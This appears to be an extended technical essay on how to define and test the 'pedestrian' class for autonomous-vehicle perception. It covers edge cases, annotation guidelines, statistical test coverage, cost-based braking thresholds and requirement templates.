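The most direct method is to list the kinds of pedestrian that the system will meet in its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to drive. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) required training data with a "sufficient range of pedestrians" for that domain. The paper mentions a range of ages, sizes, gaits and poses, but a tester can't check whether a range is sufficient without knowing what it must be sufficient for.

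In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues adapted these requirements and replaced "sufficient" with something a tester can count. They built SMIRK to publish a complete safety case for it, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK's stated use is limited to driving in a simulator on rural roads at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

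The list has eight kinds of pedestrian, taken from the simulator's catalogue: a man and a woman in each of three styles of dress (casual, business casual and business), a boy, and a male construction worker. Each appears in 616 scenarios, crossing the road in 560 (at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances) and moving along it in the other 56. That makes 4,928 scenarios with a pedestrian. Another 100 contain a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder, which SMIRK should not brake for.

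The list is explicit enough for anyone to see what it leaves out:

- wheelchair users, and anyone sitting or lying on the road, since the requirements cover only upright poses
- girls and female construction workers, who are not in the catalogue
- people pushing, pulling or riding anything
- two people side by side
- animals, mannequins and statues among the objects to ignore

Borg and colleagues acknowledge much of this and list the weakness of simulated negative examples among their main lessons. A cube, for example, does not look much like a mannequin. But they also require SMIRK to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and eight figures are weak evidence that it can.

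A deeper problem with limiting the definition to a list is that the car may not detect the people left off it. A developer can exclude snow from the operating domain because a car can detect snow and be programmed not to drive in it. But if the developer excludes wheelchair users and the detector can't recognise one, the car can't detect that it has left its domain, and it drives on. The list can therefore state which road users the developer has tested, but it shouldn't limit who counts as a pedestrian.

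### What standards and practitioners add

Three safety standards govern the safety argument and the development process, but the developer has to supply the definition of "pedestrian". ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough, such as a detector that works as designed but was never trained on wheelchairs. As Borg and colleagues summarise it, developers test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and add any they find to the known list. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including its training data. An assessor can still ask how the developer arrived at the definition and what happens when a new case turns up.

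The people who write the instructions say that new cases keep turning up. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research organisations. Gaps in the coverage of rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One example is uncertainty about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, even though construction workers are common. One participant said that guidelines can't be concise and also cover every detail. Another found that the more they tried to define such cases precisely, the more exceptions they uncovered.

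Limited money and time make this worse. Participants described annotators who skipped difficult cases to meet quotas, and a team that cut its manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. One participant estimated that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling the data properly would have.

*Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, reports similar views from 19 practitioners at five companies. One asked how to draw a bounding box around a child and how to know whether the data covered a wide enough variety of children. Another said that a requirement for the whole car is passed to the software developers and then to the annotators, and that information is likely to be lost at each step. Some no longer expect to write down every requirement in advance, so they start with a rough set and refine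 it as testing reveals what they missed.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins similarly argue in their survey that a full specification is impractical, that a partial one is the best available option, and that nobody has a good test for whether a partial one is enough.

### A sample definition

If the definition is bound to be incomplete, it should at least show where. A workable one could start with two sentences:

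"A pedestrian is any living person who is not riding in or on a vehicle. A vehicle is anything on wheels that carries a person, except a wheelchair, a mobility scooter, or something that a person on foot is pushing or pulling."

The table then settles the cases that annotators are likely to ask about.

| Status | Case | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Included | anyone standing, walking, running, sitting or lying, including a rider who has fallen off | pedestrian |
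| Included | wheelchair and mobility-scooter users | pedestrian, with the aid as an attribute |
| Included | people pushing, pulling or carrying something, such as a bicycle | pedestrian, with a separate box for a large object |
| Included | children in strollers or on someone's shoulders | pedestrian; every stroller counts as occupied |
| Included | people in costume, road workers, officers | pedestrian, with "directing traffic" as an attribute |
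| Excluded | cyclists and motorcyclists | their own classes |
| Excluded | riders of scooters, skateboards and similar devices | small-device rider |
| Excluded | people inside cars and buses | vehicle occupant |
| Excluded | mannequins, statues, pictures and reflections | human likeness |
| Undecided | someone getting on or off a device | either label is correct until the change is complete |
| Undecided | someone on a horse | pedestrian for now, counted separately |
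| Undecided | a figure that may be a person or a mannequin | pedestrian |

Annotators use the label "human likeness" for a figure they may know is made of plastic. The label doesn't permit the car to drive at the figure. Testers should count detections of likenesses separately instead of ignoring them. The definition doesn't cover right of way, which depends on local law.

Each undecided case needs a default label and a named person who will settle it. Without a default, each annotator will decide the case on their own. The best default depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

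A requirement can then combine the definition with numerical limits. In Czarnecki's sample requirement, the system must detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with a delay of at most 0.5 seconds and a position error of at most 0.5 metres. The probability of missing a pedestrian must be at most one in a billion.

### The motorised suitcase

Travellers can sit on and ride some motorised suitcases. A woman riding one along the pavement at 10 km/h is a small-device rider under the sample definition, because it has wheels, it carries her, and nobody is pushing it. That seems right, since she is moving at about twice walking pace.

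She then stops at the kerb and stays seated. Next to her, a man is sitting on an ordinary suitcase, waiting for a taxi. It has wheels and is carrying his weight, so the definition makes him a rider too, which is silly because he will stand up and walk. Adding "motorised" to the definition wouldn't help, because neither an annotator looking at a photograph nor a car can detect a motor inside a suitcase.

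The definition needs another sentence: "An object that is not recognisably made for riding counts as a vehicle only while it is carrying someone along." With this addition, both are pedestrians while they wait, and she becomes a rider when she sets off. A scooter rider waiting at the kerb is still a rider, because a scooter is recognisably made for riding.

With this change, the car won't predict that the woman will ride off, but the effect is small. If she accelerates at 1 metre per second squared up to 10 km/h, she covers about 4.5 metres in the first three seconds, as far as someone walking at 1.5 metres per second. By then the tracker should have measured her speed. If a father pulls his daughter along on the suitcase, she is a pedestrian throughout, because a person on foot is pulling it.

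The other methods handle this case less well. The woman has legs, a torso, arms and a head, so the sufficient condition classifies her as a pedestrian even at full speed. SMIRK's list doesn't include her. A network of concepts would include her only if its sources mentioned such suitcases. People who saw her photograph for a fifth of a second would probably report someone sitting down. Even the Cityscapes rule gives two answers, because she is relying on a device but could rely on her legs if necessary.

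### Checking the definition

Annotators should try out the definition before anyone trains a detector on it. Several of them label the same images independently, and the definition's author looks at where their labels differ. Czarnecki treats this disagreement as a measure of how unclear a concept is, using "pedestrian or cyclist?" as his example, and suggests that some labels may need as many as six independent votes. If six trained annotators split three to three, the definition is probably at fault, and its author should rewrite it and test it on new images.

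As with the Cityscapes pixel scores, high overall agreement can hide disagreement about rare cases. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 people and agree on all 950 ordinary walkers but on only 30 of the 50 contested cases. Their agreement is 98% overall but 60% on the contested cases. If each of them labels half of the contested cases as pedestrians, they would agree on 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. The three annotators of the Gothenburg e-scooter images scored 0.94 for e-scooter riders, so agreement can be much higher when the rule is clear. High agreement doesn't prove that the rule is sensible, however, because annotators could agree perfectly on a wrong label, such as calling the man waiting for his taxi a vehicle.

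Testers next check coverage by counting, for each row of the table, how many different people the test data contains in daylight and darkness, near and far, and fully visible and partly hidden. They should count people rather than frames, because 100 frames of one wheelchair user are little more than one test. If a row is empty, the detector's performance on that case is unknown, whatever its overall score.

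When a row has data and the detector made no mistakes, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate. If the detector misses a fraction *p* of wheelchair users, the chance that it finds all of them in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

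For example, a detector that finds all 300 wheelchair users in a test probably misses fewer than 1% of them. With a single miss, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If a test contains 10,000 pedestrians and the detector finds them all, the limit for pedestrians in general is 0.03%. But if only 20 of them used wheelchairs, the limit for wheelchair users is about 14%. (With so few trials, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3 ÷ 20.)

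The trials also have to be independent, as the SMIRK example shows. Borg and colleagues kept three of their eight figures (the woman in business clothes, the boy and the construction worker) out of training and used them for the final check, with 616 scenarios each, or 1,848 in total. If SMIRK had found the pedestrian in every scenario, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.2%. That would be a fair figure for those three people at new speeds and angles. For people who look different, the sample size is three, and a perfect score would still be compatible with failing on up to 63% of them.

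Demonstrating Czarnecki's miss rate of one in a billion would take three billion independent encounters without a miss. No test programme will stage that many, let alone for each row of the table, so developers have to support such a figure in other ways, such as showing that different sensors rarely miss the same person. For wheelchair users, a more realistic starting point is a limit of 1%, which takes 300 encounters without a miss.

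If a change to the definition moves, for example, people on horses out of the pedestrian class, annotators have to find and relabel the old examples, and testers have to recalculate the scores. One specialist whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. As a remedy, they report numbering each version of the guidelines and recording which version each batch of labels followed.

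## Assigning contested cases by the consequences of error

A written definition helps annotators label a woman on a motorised suitcase, but an approaching car may not be able to classify her. Engineers can also settle such cases by asking what would go wrong if the car mistook an object for a person or a person for an object.

Errors that count equally in a detector's score can have very different consequences. Under Autoware's default side gaps, a cyclist labelled "pedestrian" gets 20 centimetres more room. A pedestrian labelled "bicycle" gets 20 centimetres less, and one labelled "unknown" gets 70 centimetres less.

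In the slides *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki separates harmless perception errors from dangerous ones. An error doesn't matter for safety if the same actions are safe in both the perceived and the real situation. It is a potential risk if it makes the car classify an unsafe action as safe. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a graded version, "incurred severity", which is the worst harm the car's actions could cause with its actual perception minus the worst harm they could cause with a reference perception system.

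How much a missed detection matters therefore depends on where the pedestrian is. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that missing a pedestrian on a sidewalk may pose negligible risk, while missing one in the car's path could be catastrophic.

### The threshold for braking

Comparing two expected costs gave the threshold for obeying an officer's signal, and the same method gives a threshold for braking. Suppose the car must brake to avoid hitting an object in its path. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a person, *C*_hit the cost of hitting a person, and *C*_brake the cost of braking needlessly.

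Braking is better when *p* × *C*_hit is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_brake, which rearranges to *p* > *C*_brake ÷ (*C*_brake + *C*_hit).

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives the example of an unnoticed collision that is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, which would put the threshold for *p* at 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the threshold is about 0.1%. A car that brakes only when *p* is above 50% behaves as if the two errors were equally bad.

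For an object beside the road, *p* has to be the chance that it is a person multiplied by the chance that the person will be in the car's path when the car arrives. If the detector gives an object a 30% chance of being a person, that 30% is only the first factor in *p*. Suppose gentle braking counts as 1 unit of harm, hard braking as 5 and hitting a person as 1,000. The thresholds for *p* are then 0.1% for gentle braking and 0.5% for hard braking.

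| Where the object is | Chance of being in the path | *p* | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a fence | 0.1% | 0.03% | keep going |
| At the kerb | 1% | 0.3% | brake gently |
| In the lane | 100% | 30% | brake hard if gentle braking isn't enough |

Speed determines how long the car can wait for better evidence. At 50 km/h, a car 40 metres from the object needs about 14 metres to stop at 7 m/s², so it has 1.9 seconds to look again before it must brake. At 80 km/h it needs 35 metres and has only 0.2 seconds. These figures ignore the time the brakes take to build up force. A faster car has to act on weaker evidence, or slow down early enough to get more.

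Traffic close behind makes hard braking more dangerous. Suppose a second car is 10 metres behind the first, both are travelling at 50 km/h, and the second driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the first car also brakes at 7 m/s², the second hits it at about 25 km/h. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap never falls below 7 metres. A car close behind might therefore raise the penalty for hard braking from 5 units to 20, and the threshold for hard braking from 0.5% to 2%, while hardly affecting gentle braking. The object in the lane, at 30%, is still far above the threshold.

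The weak point of this method is its reliance on accurate probabilities. A threshold of 0.1% is useful only if about one in a thousand objects with that score is a person, and checking this takes many thousands of objects. The class probabilities that Ivanovic and colleagues examined in the Lyft recordings were overconfident, so engineers can't assume that a low score means a low risk.

### Falling back to a broader class

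The next three rules deal with uncertainty about a single object. A car is travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s) towards a point 25 metres ahead where a footpath from a park meets the road. A girl on an e-scooter is beside a hedge on the footpath, 10 metres to the right of the car's path. The detector assigns her probabilities of 0.45 for vegetation, 0.30 for pedestrian and 0.25 for small-device rider.

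A detector that reports only the most likely class will label her as vegetation, even though the probabilities it assigns to the different classes of person add up to 0.55. The first rule is to fall back to a superclass when the narrow class is uncertain, so that the planner receives "person, type uncertain".

Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker (2024), in *Hierarchical Insights*, trained a lidar network that can give a broad label when it can't support a narrow one. Its labels form a tree, with narrow classes such as "bicyclist" at the bottom, broader groups above them, then "static" and "dynamic", and finally "any". To allow this, training counts both the narrow label and all the broader ones above it as correct. In one recording, an ordinary network labelled a nearby child with a scooter "vegetation", while theirs labelled the child "dynamic".

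The network scored 58.0 when it had to choose a narrow class, compared with 55.5 for the same design with ordinary training. The score measures how well the labelled areas overlap those marked by the annotators. When correct broad answers counted in full, the network scored 68.7. The ordinary network reached 58.8 with a simple rule that gave broader answers when its confidence was low. The new method added about 6% to the running time.

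Dreissig and colleagues suggest that a system could be required to classify vulnerable road users as dynamic in at least 90% of cases. That seems too weak for people near the car's path, because the system could still mistake one in ten for a static object such as a bush or a wall. "Dynamic" also includes cars, so the planner should treat a dynamic object of unknown type as a person until there is evidence of a vehicle body.

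Czarnecki extends the rule from classes to measurements by treating an uncertain speed as a range of speeds. An action then counts as safe only if it is safe in every situation the vague description covers. This is the central idea of *PURSS* (2020), a framework he developed with Salay and others. *PURSS* builds on *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which turns a driver's duty of care into mathematical rules and separates sensing mistakes that affect safety from those that affect only comfort.

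The slides set different error limits for different levels of the tree. The system may have at most a one in a billion chance of being wrong about whether something is blocking the lane. The limit for telling a static obstruction from a vehicle is one in 10,000, and the system has to meet it only 90% of the time. When the type is unclear, the car can keep the distance it would need for a stationary object, which is also enough for a moving vehicle ahead.

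A classifier can also output a set of classes. Kooij, Cuzzolin and Bradley (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, put such a classifier in an automated racing car, which slowed down when its classification was uncertain. Because the classifier was applied to the layout of the road ahead, the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for classifying people.

### Planning for every class that is still plausible

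The object by the hedge is probably a person, but the car can't determine from that alone how fast she might move. At its current speed, the car will reach the footpath in 2.5 seconds.

- A bush will still be 10 metres from the car's path.
- Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second will be about 6 metres from it.
- A rider at 4.3 metres per second, the average speed in Trondheim, will enter the path after 2.3 seconds and leave it after 2.8, so the car will hit her.

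The planner shouldn't average these forecasts. Weighted by the detector's probabilities, the average speed is 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 4.3 = 1.5 metres per second, which puts the object 6 metres from the car's path when the car arrives. The average forecast shows no conflict, despite a 25% chance that the object is a rider who could be directly in front of the car.

The second rule is to plan for the movements of every class that is still plausible. In this case, if the car brakes at 2 m/s², it will still be almost 5 metres short of the footpath when the rider has crossed. If the object turns out after one second to be a bush, the car can speed up again at the same rate and will have lost only 0.2 seconds.

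Making a separate forecast for each class may not be the best way to implement this. Ivanovic and colleagues tested a predictor that made one forecast per class and weighted them by the class probabilities. On the Tokyo recordings, its average error was 0.84 metres, compared with 0.65 for a single network that received all the probabilities. When they gave the single network equal probabilities for every class, its forecasts spread out, as they should. But a low average error doesn't show that the spread is wide enough to include a fast rider, so testers should check that separately.

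### Keeping the motion when the label changes

One second later, the car has slowed to 8 metres per second and is 16 metres from the footpath. The girl has moved 4.3 metres and is 5.7 metres from the car's path. The detector has recognised the scooter, but then a parked van hides it, and her label changes from "small-device rider" to "pedestrian".

If the tracker discards her history and the system assumes walking pace, the system predicts she will reach the car's path in 3.8 seconds, so the car speeds up again at 2 m/s² and reaches the footpath in 1.7 seconds. But she is still riding at 4.3 m/s and is in the car's path from 1.3 to 1.8 seconds, so the car hits her. If the tracker keeps her measured speed, the car continues to brake and stays clear.

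The third rule is therefore always to keep an object's past motion when its label changes. Uber's system discarded it in Tempe. The tracker may have jumped to a different object, so it can keep the old speed as one possibility until new positions contradict it. In 0.3 seconds, the girl would move 1.3 metres and a bush would not move, so the tracker could usually tell quickly whether the old speed still applied.

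### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can also detect an obstacle without classifying it. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which are full or soon will be, so it can detect someone in a bear suit without recognizing them as a person.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler system that backs up the main one and does not use object classes. It takes the main system's planned path, calculates the strip of road the car's body will sweep over, and keeps only the lidar points inside that strip. It brakes if an object there is close and blocks enough of the strip, or if the object's motion makes a collision imminent.

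In a simulation of 200,000 encounters between a car travelling at 3 to 30 km/h and a person-sized object crossing its path, an emergency braking system ordered needless emergency braking in 1.12% of the harmless encounters. It gave no order in 24.2% of the collisions that immediate braking could have avoided. When it did order braking, it did so 0.35 seconds before impact on average. The simulated brakes took about that long to reach full force, so many of these orders probably made the collision less severe without preventing it.

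A more basic limitation is that the system does not respond to a person until they are inside the strip. In 93,840 (73%) of the 128,503 encounters that would have ended in a collision, the collision was already unavoidable by then. Pan and colleagues intend the main system to handle people it can detect approaching the strip. To do so, it must forecast their movement, and knowing each person's class can improve that forecast.

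*VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that gives each pixel of a camera image one rank for drivability and another for vulnerability, meaning how bad it would be to hit whatever is there. The top vulnerability rank is for unprotected living things such as pedestrians, cyclists and animals. The ranks keep some of the useful information in a class without naming the class, so they distinguish a deer from a mattress when a system might otherwise label both "unknown".

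On real photographs of objects absent from the training data, the network marked 98.6% of the objects' pixels as not drivable. Ordinary networks trained on the same ranks did about as well. The network gave the correct rank to 77.5% of the pixels showing the most vulnerable objects, compared with 69.6% for the best ordinary network. In simulated scenes with new objects, it ranked only 54.9% of such pixels correctly. So the network nearly always classified a strange object as something the car shouldn't drive into, but often failed to identify a living one as alive.

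Ranking objects makes the definition problem smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues took the object types for their training labels from a simulator in which every object's type is already specified. Somebody still had to decide which types belong in the top rank, and would have to decide again for a mannequin.

### Needless braking, values and right of way

One objection to these rules is that an always cautious car will brake needlessly and cause rear-end crashes. Zoox's record of hard braking shows that the danger is real. A car with the false-alarm rate that Pan and colleagues measured would make 11 emergency stops per thousand harmless encounters of the kind they simulated, which is far too many for a city taxi. Czarnecki also concedes that the safety rules he builds on make a car more conservative than a human driver, for example when merging.

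Most of the caution can take the form of gentle braking. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* describes a 2023 simulation in which a car detects a crossing pedestrian 55 metres away. The car first brakes at 4 m/s², increases to 7 m/s² only when the remaining distance falls to the safe minimum, and stops in time. The right balance also depends on the road. Singh, Hari and colleagues, in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that perception needs both high recall and high precision on a highway, but could need only high recall in a pedestrian zone, where needless braking does less harm.

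Another objection is that the cost figures are value judgements, which engineers have no special authority to make. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, show how much depends on them. They applied three sets of costs to the output of one network, which labels every pixel of a street image. These are the results for people in the part of the image where the road usually is:

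| Costs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Favour people outside the car | 41% | 99.8% |
| All errors equally bad | 90% | 95% |
| Favour the car's passenger | 94% | 70% |

The objection is correct, but leaving the costs out doesn't avoid the judgement. Chan and colleagues point out that choosing the most likely class amounts to giving every error the same cost. Hardly anyone would defend equal costs if a developer had to write them down. Developers should publish their costs and show which decisions depend on them. If the cost of hitting a person rises from 1,000 units to 10,000, the threshold for gentle braking falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. This changes the response to the object behind the fence, at 0.03%, but not to the one in the lane. The cost of hitting a person should also be the same for everyone, so that an attribute such as "wheelchair" can't lower it.

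The hardest objection to answer is that right of way and obedience still need classes. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, listed the duties that German traffic law gives a driver towards each kind of object and merged the kinds that carry identical duties, which left 39 legal categories. They found only two cases in which a car could safely fall back to a broader category, because most confusions between legal categories directly break a rule.

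US law requires a car to wait for a stopped school bus, even if the lane beside it is empty. A system that only looks for obstacles would drive on, however cautious it is around them, so the car has to recognise the bus as a school bus.

Mori and colleagues treat nearly every broken rule as critical, but the consequences vary a great deal. Yielding to a cyclist who should have waited delays the car by a few seconds. Engineers can use a road user's broad class to decide whether to brake and how much room to leave, and use narrow classes for duties that depend on them. When a narrow class is uncertain, the car should follow whichever rule would do less harm if wrongly applied. This usually means waiting, but not when an ambulance needs the lane.

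### Models trained end to end

Some developers train a single model to turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Such a model need not produce a list of labelled objects, so it may depend less on a definition of a pedestrian. It never has to assign a scooter rider to one of eight classes, and it can learn from human drivers how much room to give her without classifying her.

Developers of training data for these models still name types of road user. *Impromptu VLA* (2025) includes a question on whether any vulnerable road users, "such as cyclists, motorcyclists, or pedestrians", are within 20 metres. Whoever answers it has to decide whether a wheelchair user or a mannequin counts, and the model learns from that decision. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) sorts vehicles into seven types, including emergency vehicles and school buses, and describes how each important object affects the car's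 path or right of way.

Removing the labels from the model also makes its mistakes harder to investigate. With a separate predictor, Ivanovic and colleagues could relabel every car as a pedestrian and see what changed. The Tempe investigators could follow the failure second by second because Uber's system had recorded its labels.

End-to-end training can remove the "pedestrian" category from a car's software, but testers still need to name pedestrians and other road users in the test plan, because an average over all driving can hide failures with rare road users. Someone has to decide to include encounters with wheelchair users, for example, and the results have to appear in the safety argument.

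### A response, a label and a permitted error

Shahbeigi and colleagues offer a template for requirements on machine-learned perception. It specifies the context, the condition, what to measure, the limit, the number of consecutive inputs, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. They applied it to lane detection, where a single bad frame may be harmless but a long run of bad frames can take the car out of its lane.

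A requirement in this form for a contested case might be: "In daylight on roads with a limit of 50 km/h, when a wheelchair user could reach the car's path, perception shall report a person from at least 40 metres away, with no gap longer than five frames, in at least 99% of encounters, with 95% confidence." At ten frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres during the longest permitted gap. Singh and colleagues propose finding such limits in simulation by adding errors to the car's perception until the car is no longer safe.

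The table uses two limits, following Czarnecki's division between detecting an obstruction and identifying it. In every case that involves a real person, the system may miss the person in at most 1% of encounters. This limit is a starting point for testing, not an acceptable rate of collisions. The system may mistake the type of person more often, here up to 10% of the time, as long as the mistake never makes the car less careful. The last column gives the errors permitted in addition to misses.

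| Case | Required response | Label | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushing, pulling or carrying something | leave room for the person and the object | pedestrian, with a separate box for a large object | wrong type of object in 10%; object left out of the side gap in 1% |
| Person getting on or off a device | plan for walking and riding | pedestrian or rider | either label until half a second after the change |
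| Rider of a scooter, skateboard or similar device | leave as much room as for a pedestrian; allow for cycling speed | small-device rider | labelled pedestrian or cyclist in 10%, if the forecast keeps the measured speed |
| Wheelchair user | protect as a pedestrian; allow for movement in any direction | pedestrian, with the aid as an attribute | aid not recorded in 10% |
| Child | slow down earlier; allow for a sudden run | pedestrian, with "child" as an attribute | recorded as an adult in 10%; the reverse without limit |
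| Person in costume | treat like any other pedestrian | pedestrian | labelled "unknown" in 10%, if the car still treats it as a person |
| Person lying in the road | stop, or stay stopped | pedestrian | wrong posture without limit; losing track of the person counts as a miss |
| Mannequin, statue or test dummy | stop if it is in the path; slow down if a person there could reach the path | human likeness | labelled a person without limit; a person labelled a likeness counts as a miss |
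| Picture of a person | ignore only after measuring that it is flat | human likeness | gentle braking without limit; hard braking in 1% |
| Reflection of a person | allow for a real person at the mirrored position | human likeness | gentle braking without limit; hard braking in 1% |
| Officer or flagger directing traffic | protect as a pedestrian; stop even if the signal is doubtful; go through a red light only if it is clear | pedestrian, with "directing traffic" as an attribute | "stop" missed in 1%; 2% of the "go" signals it acts on are false |
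| Person-sized object that the system can't identify | plan for a walker and a rider; keep the tracking history | unknown, possible person | treated as a person without limit |
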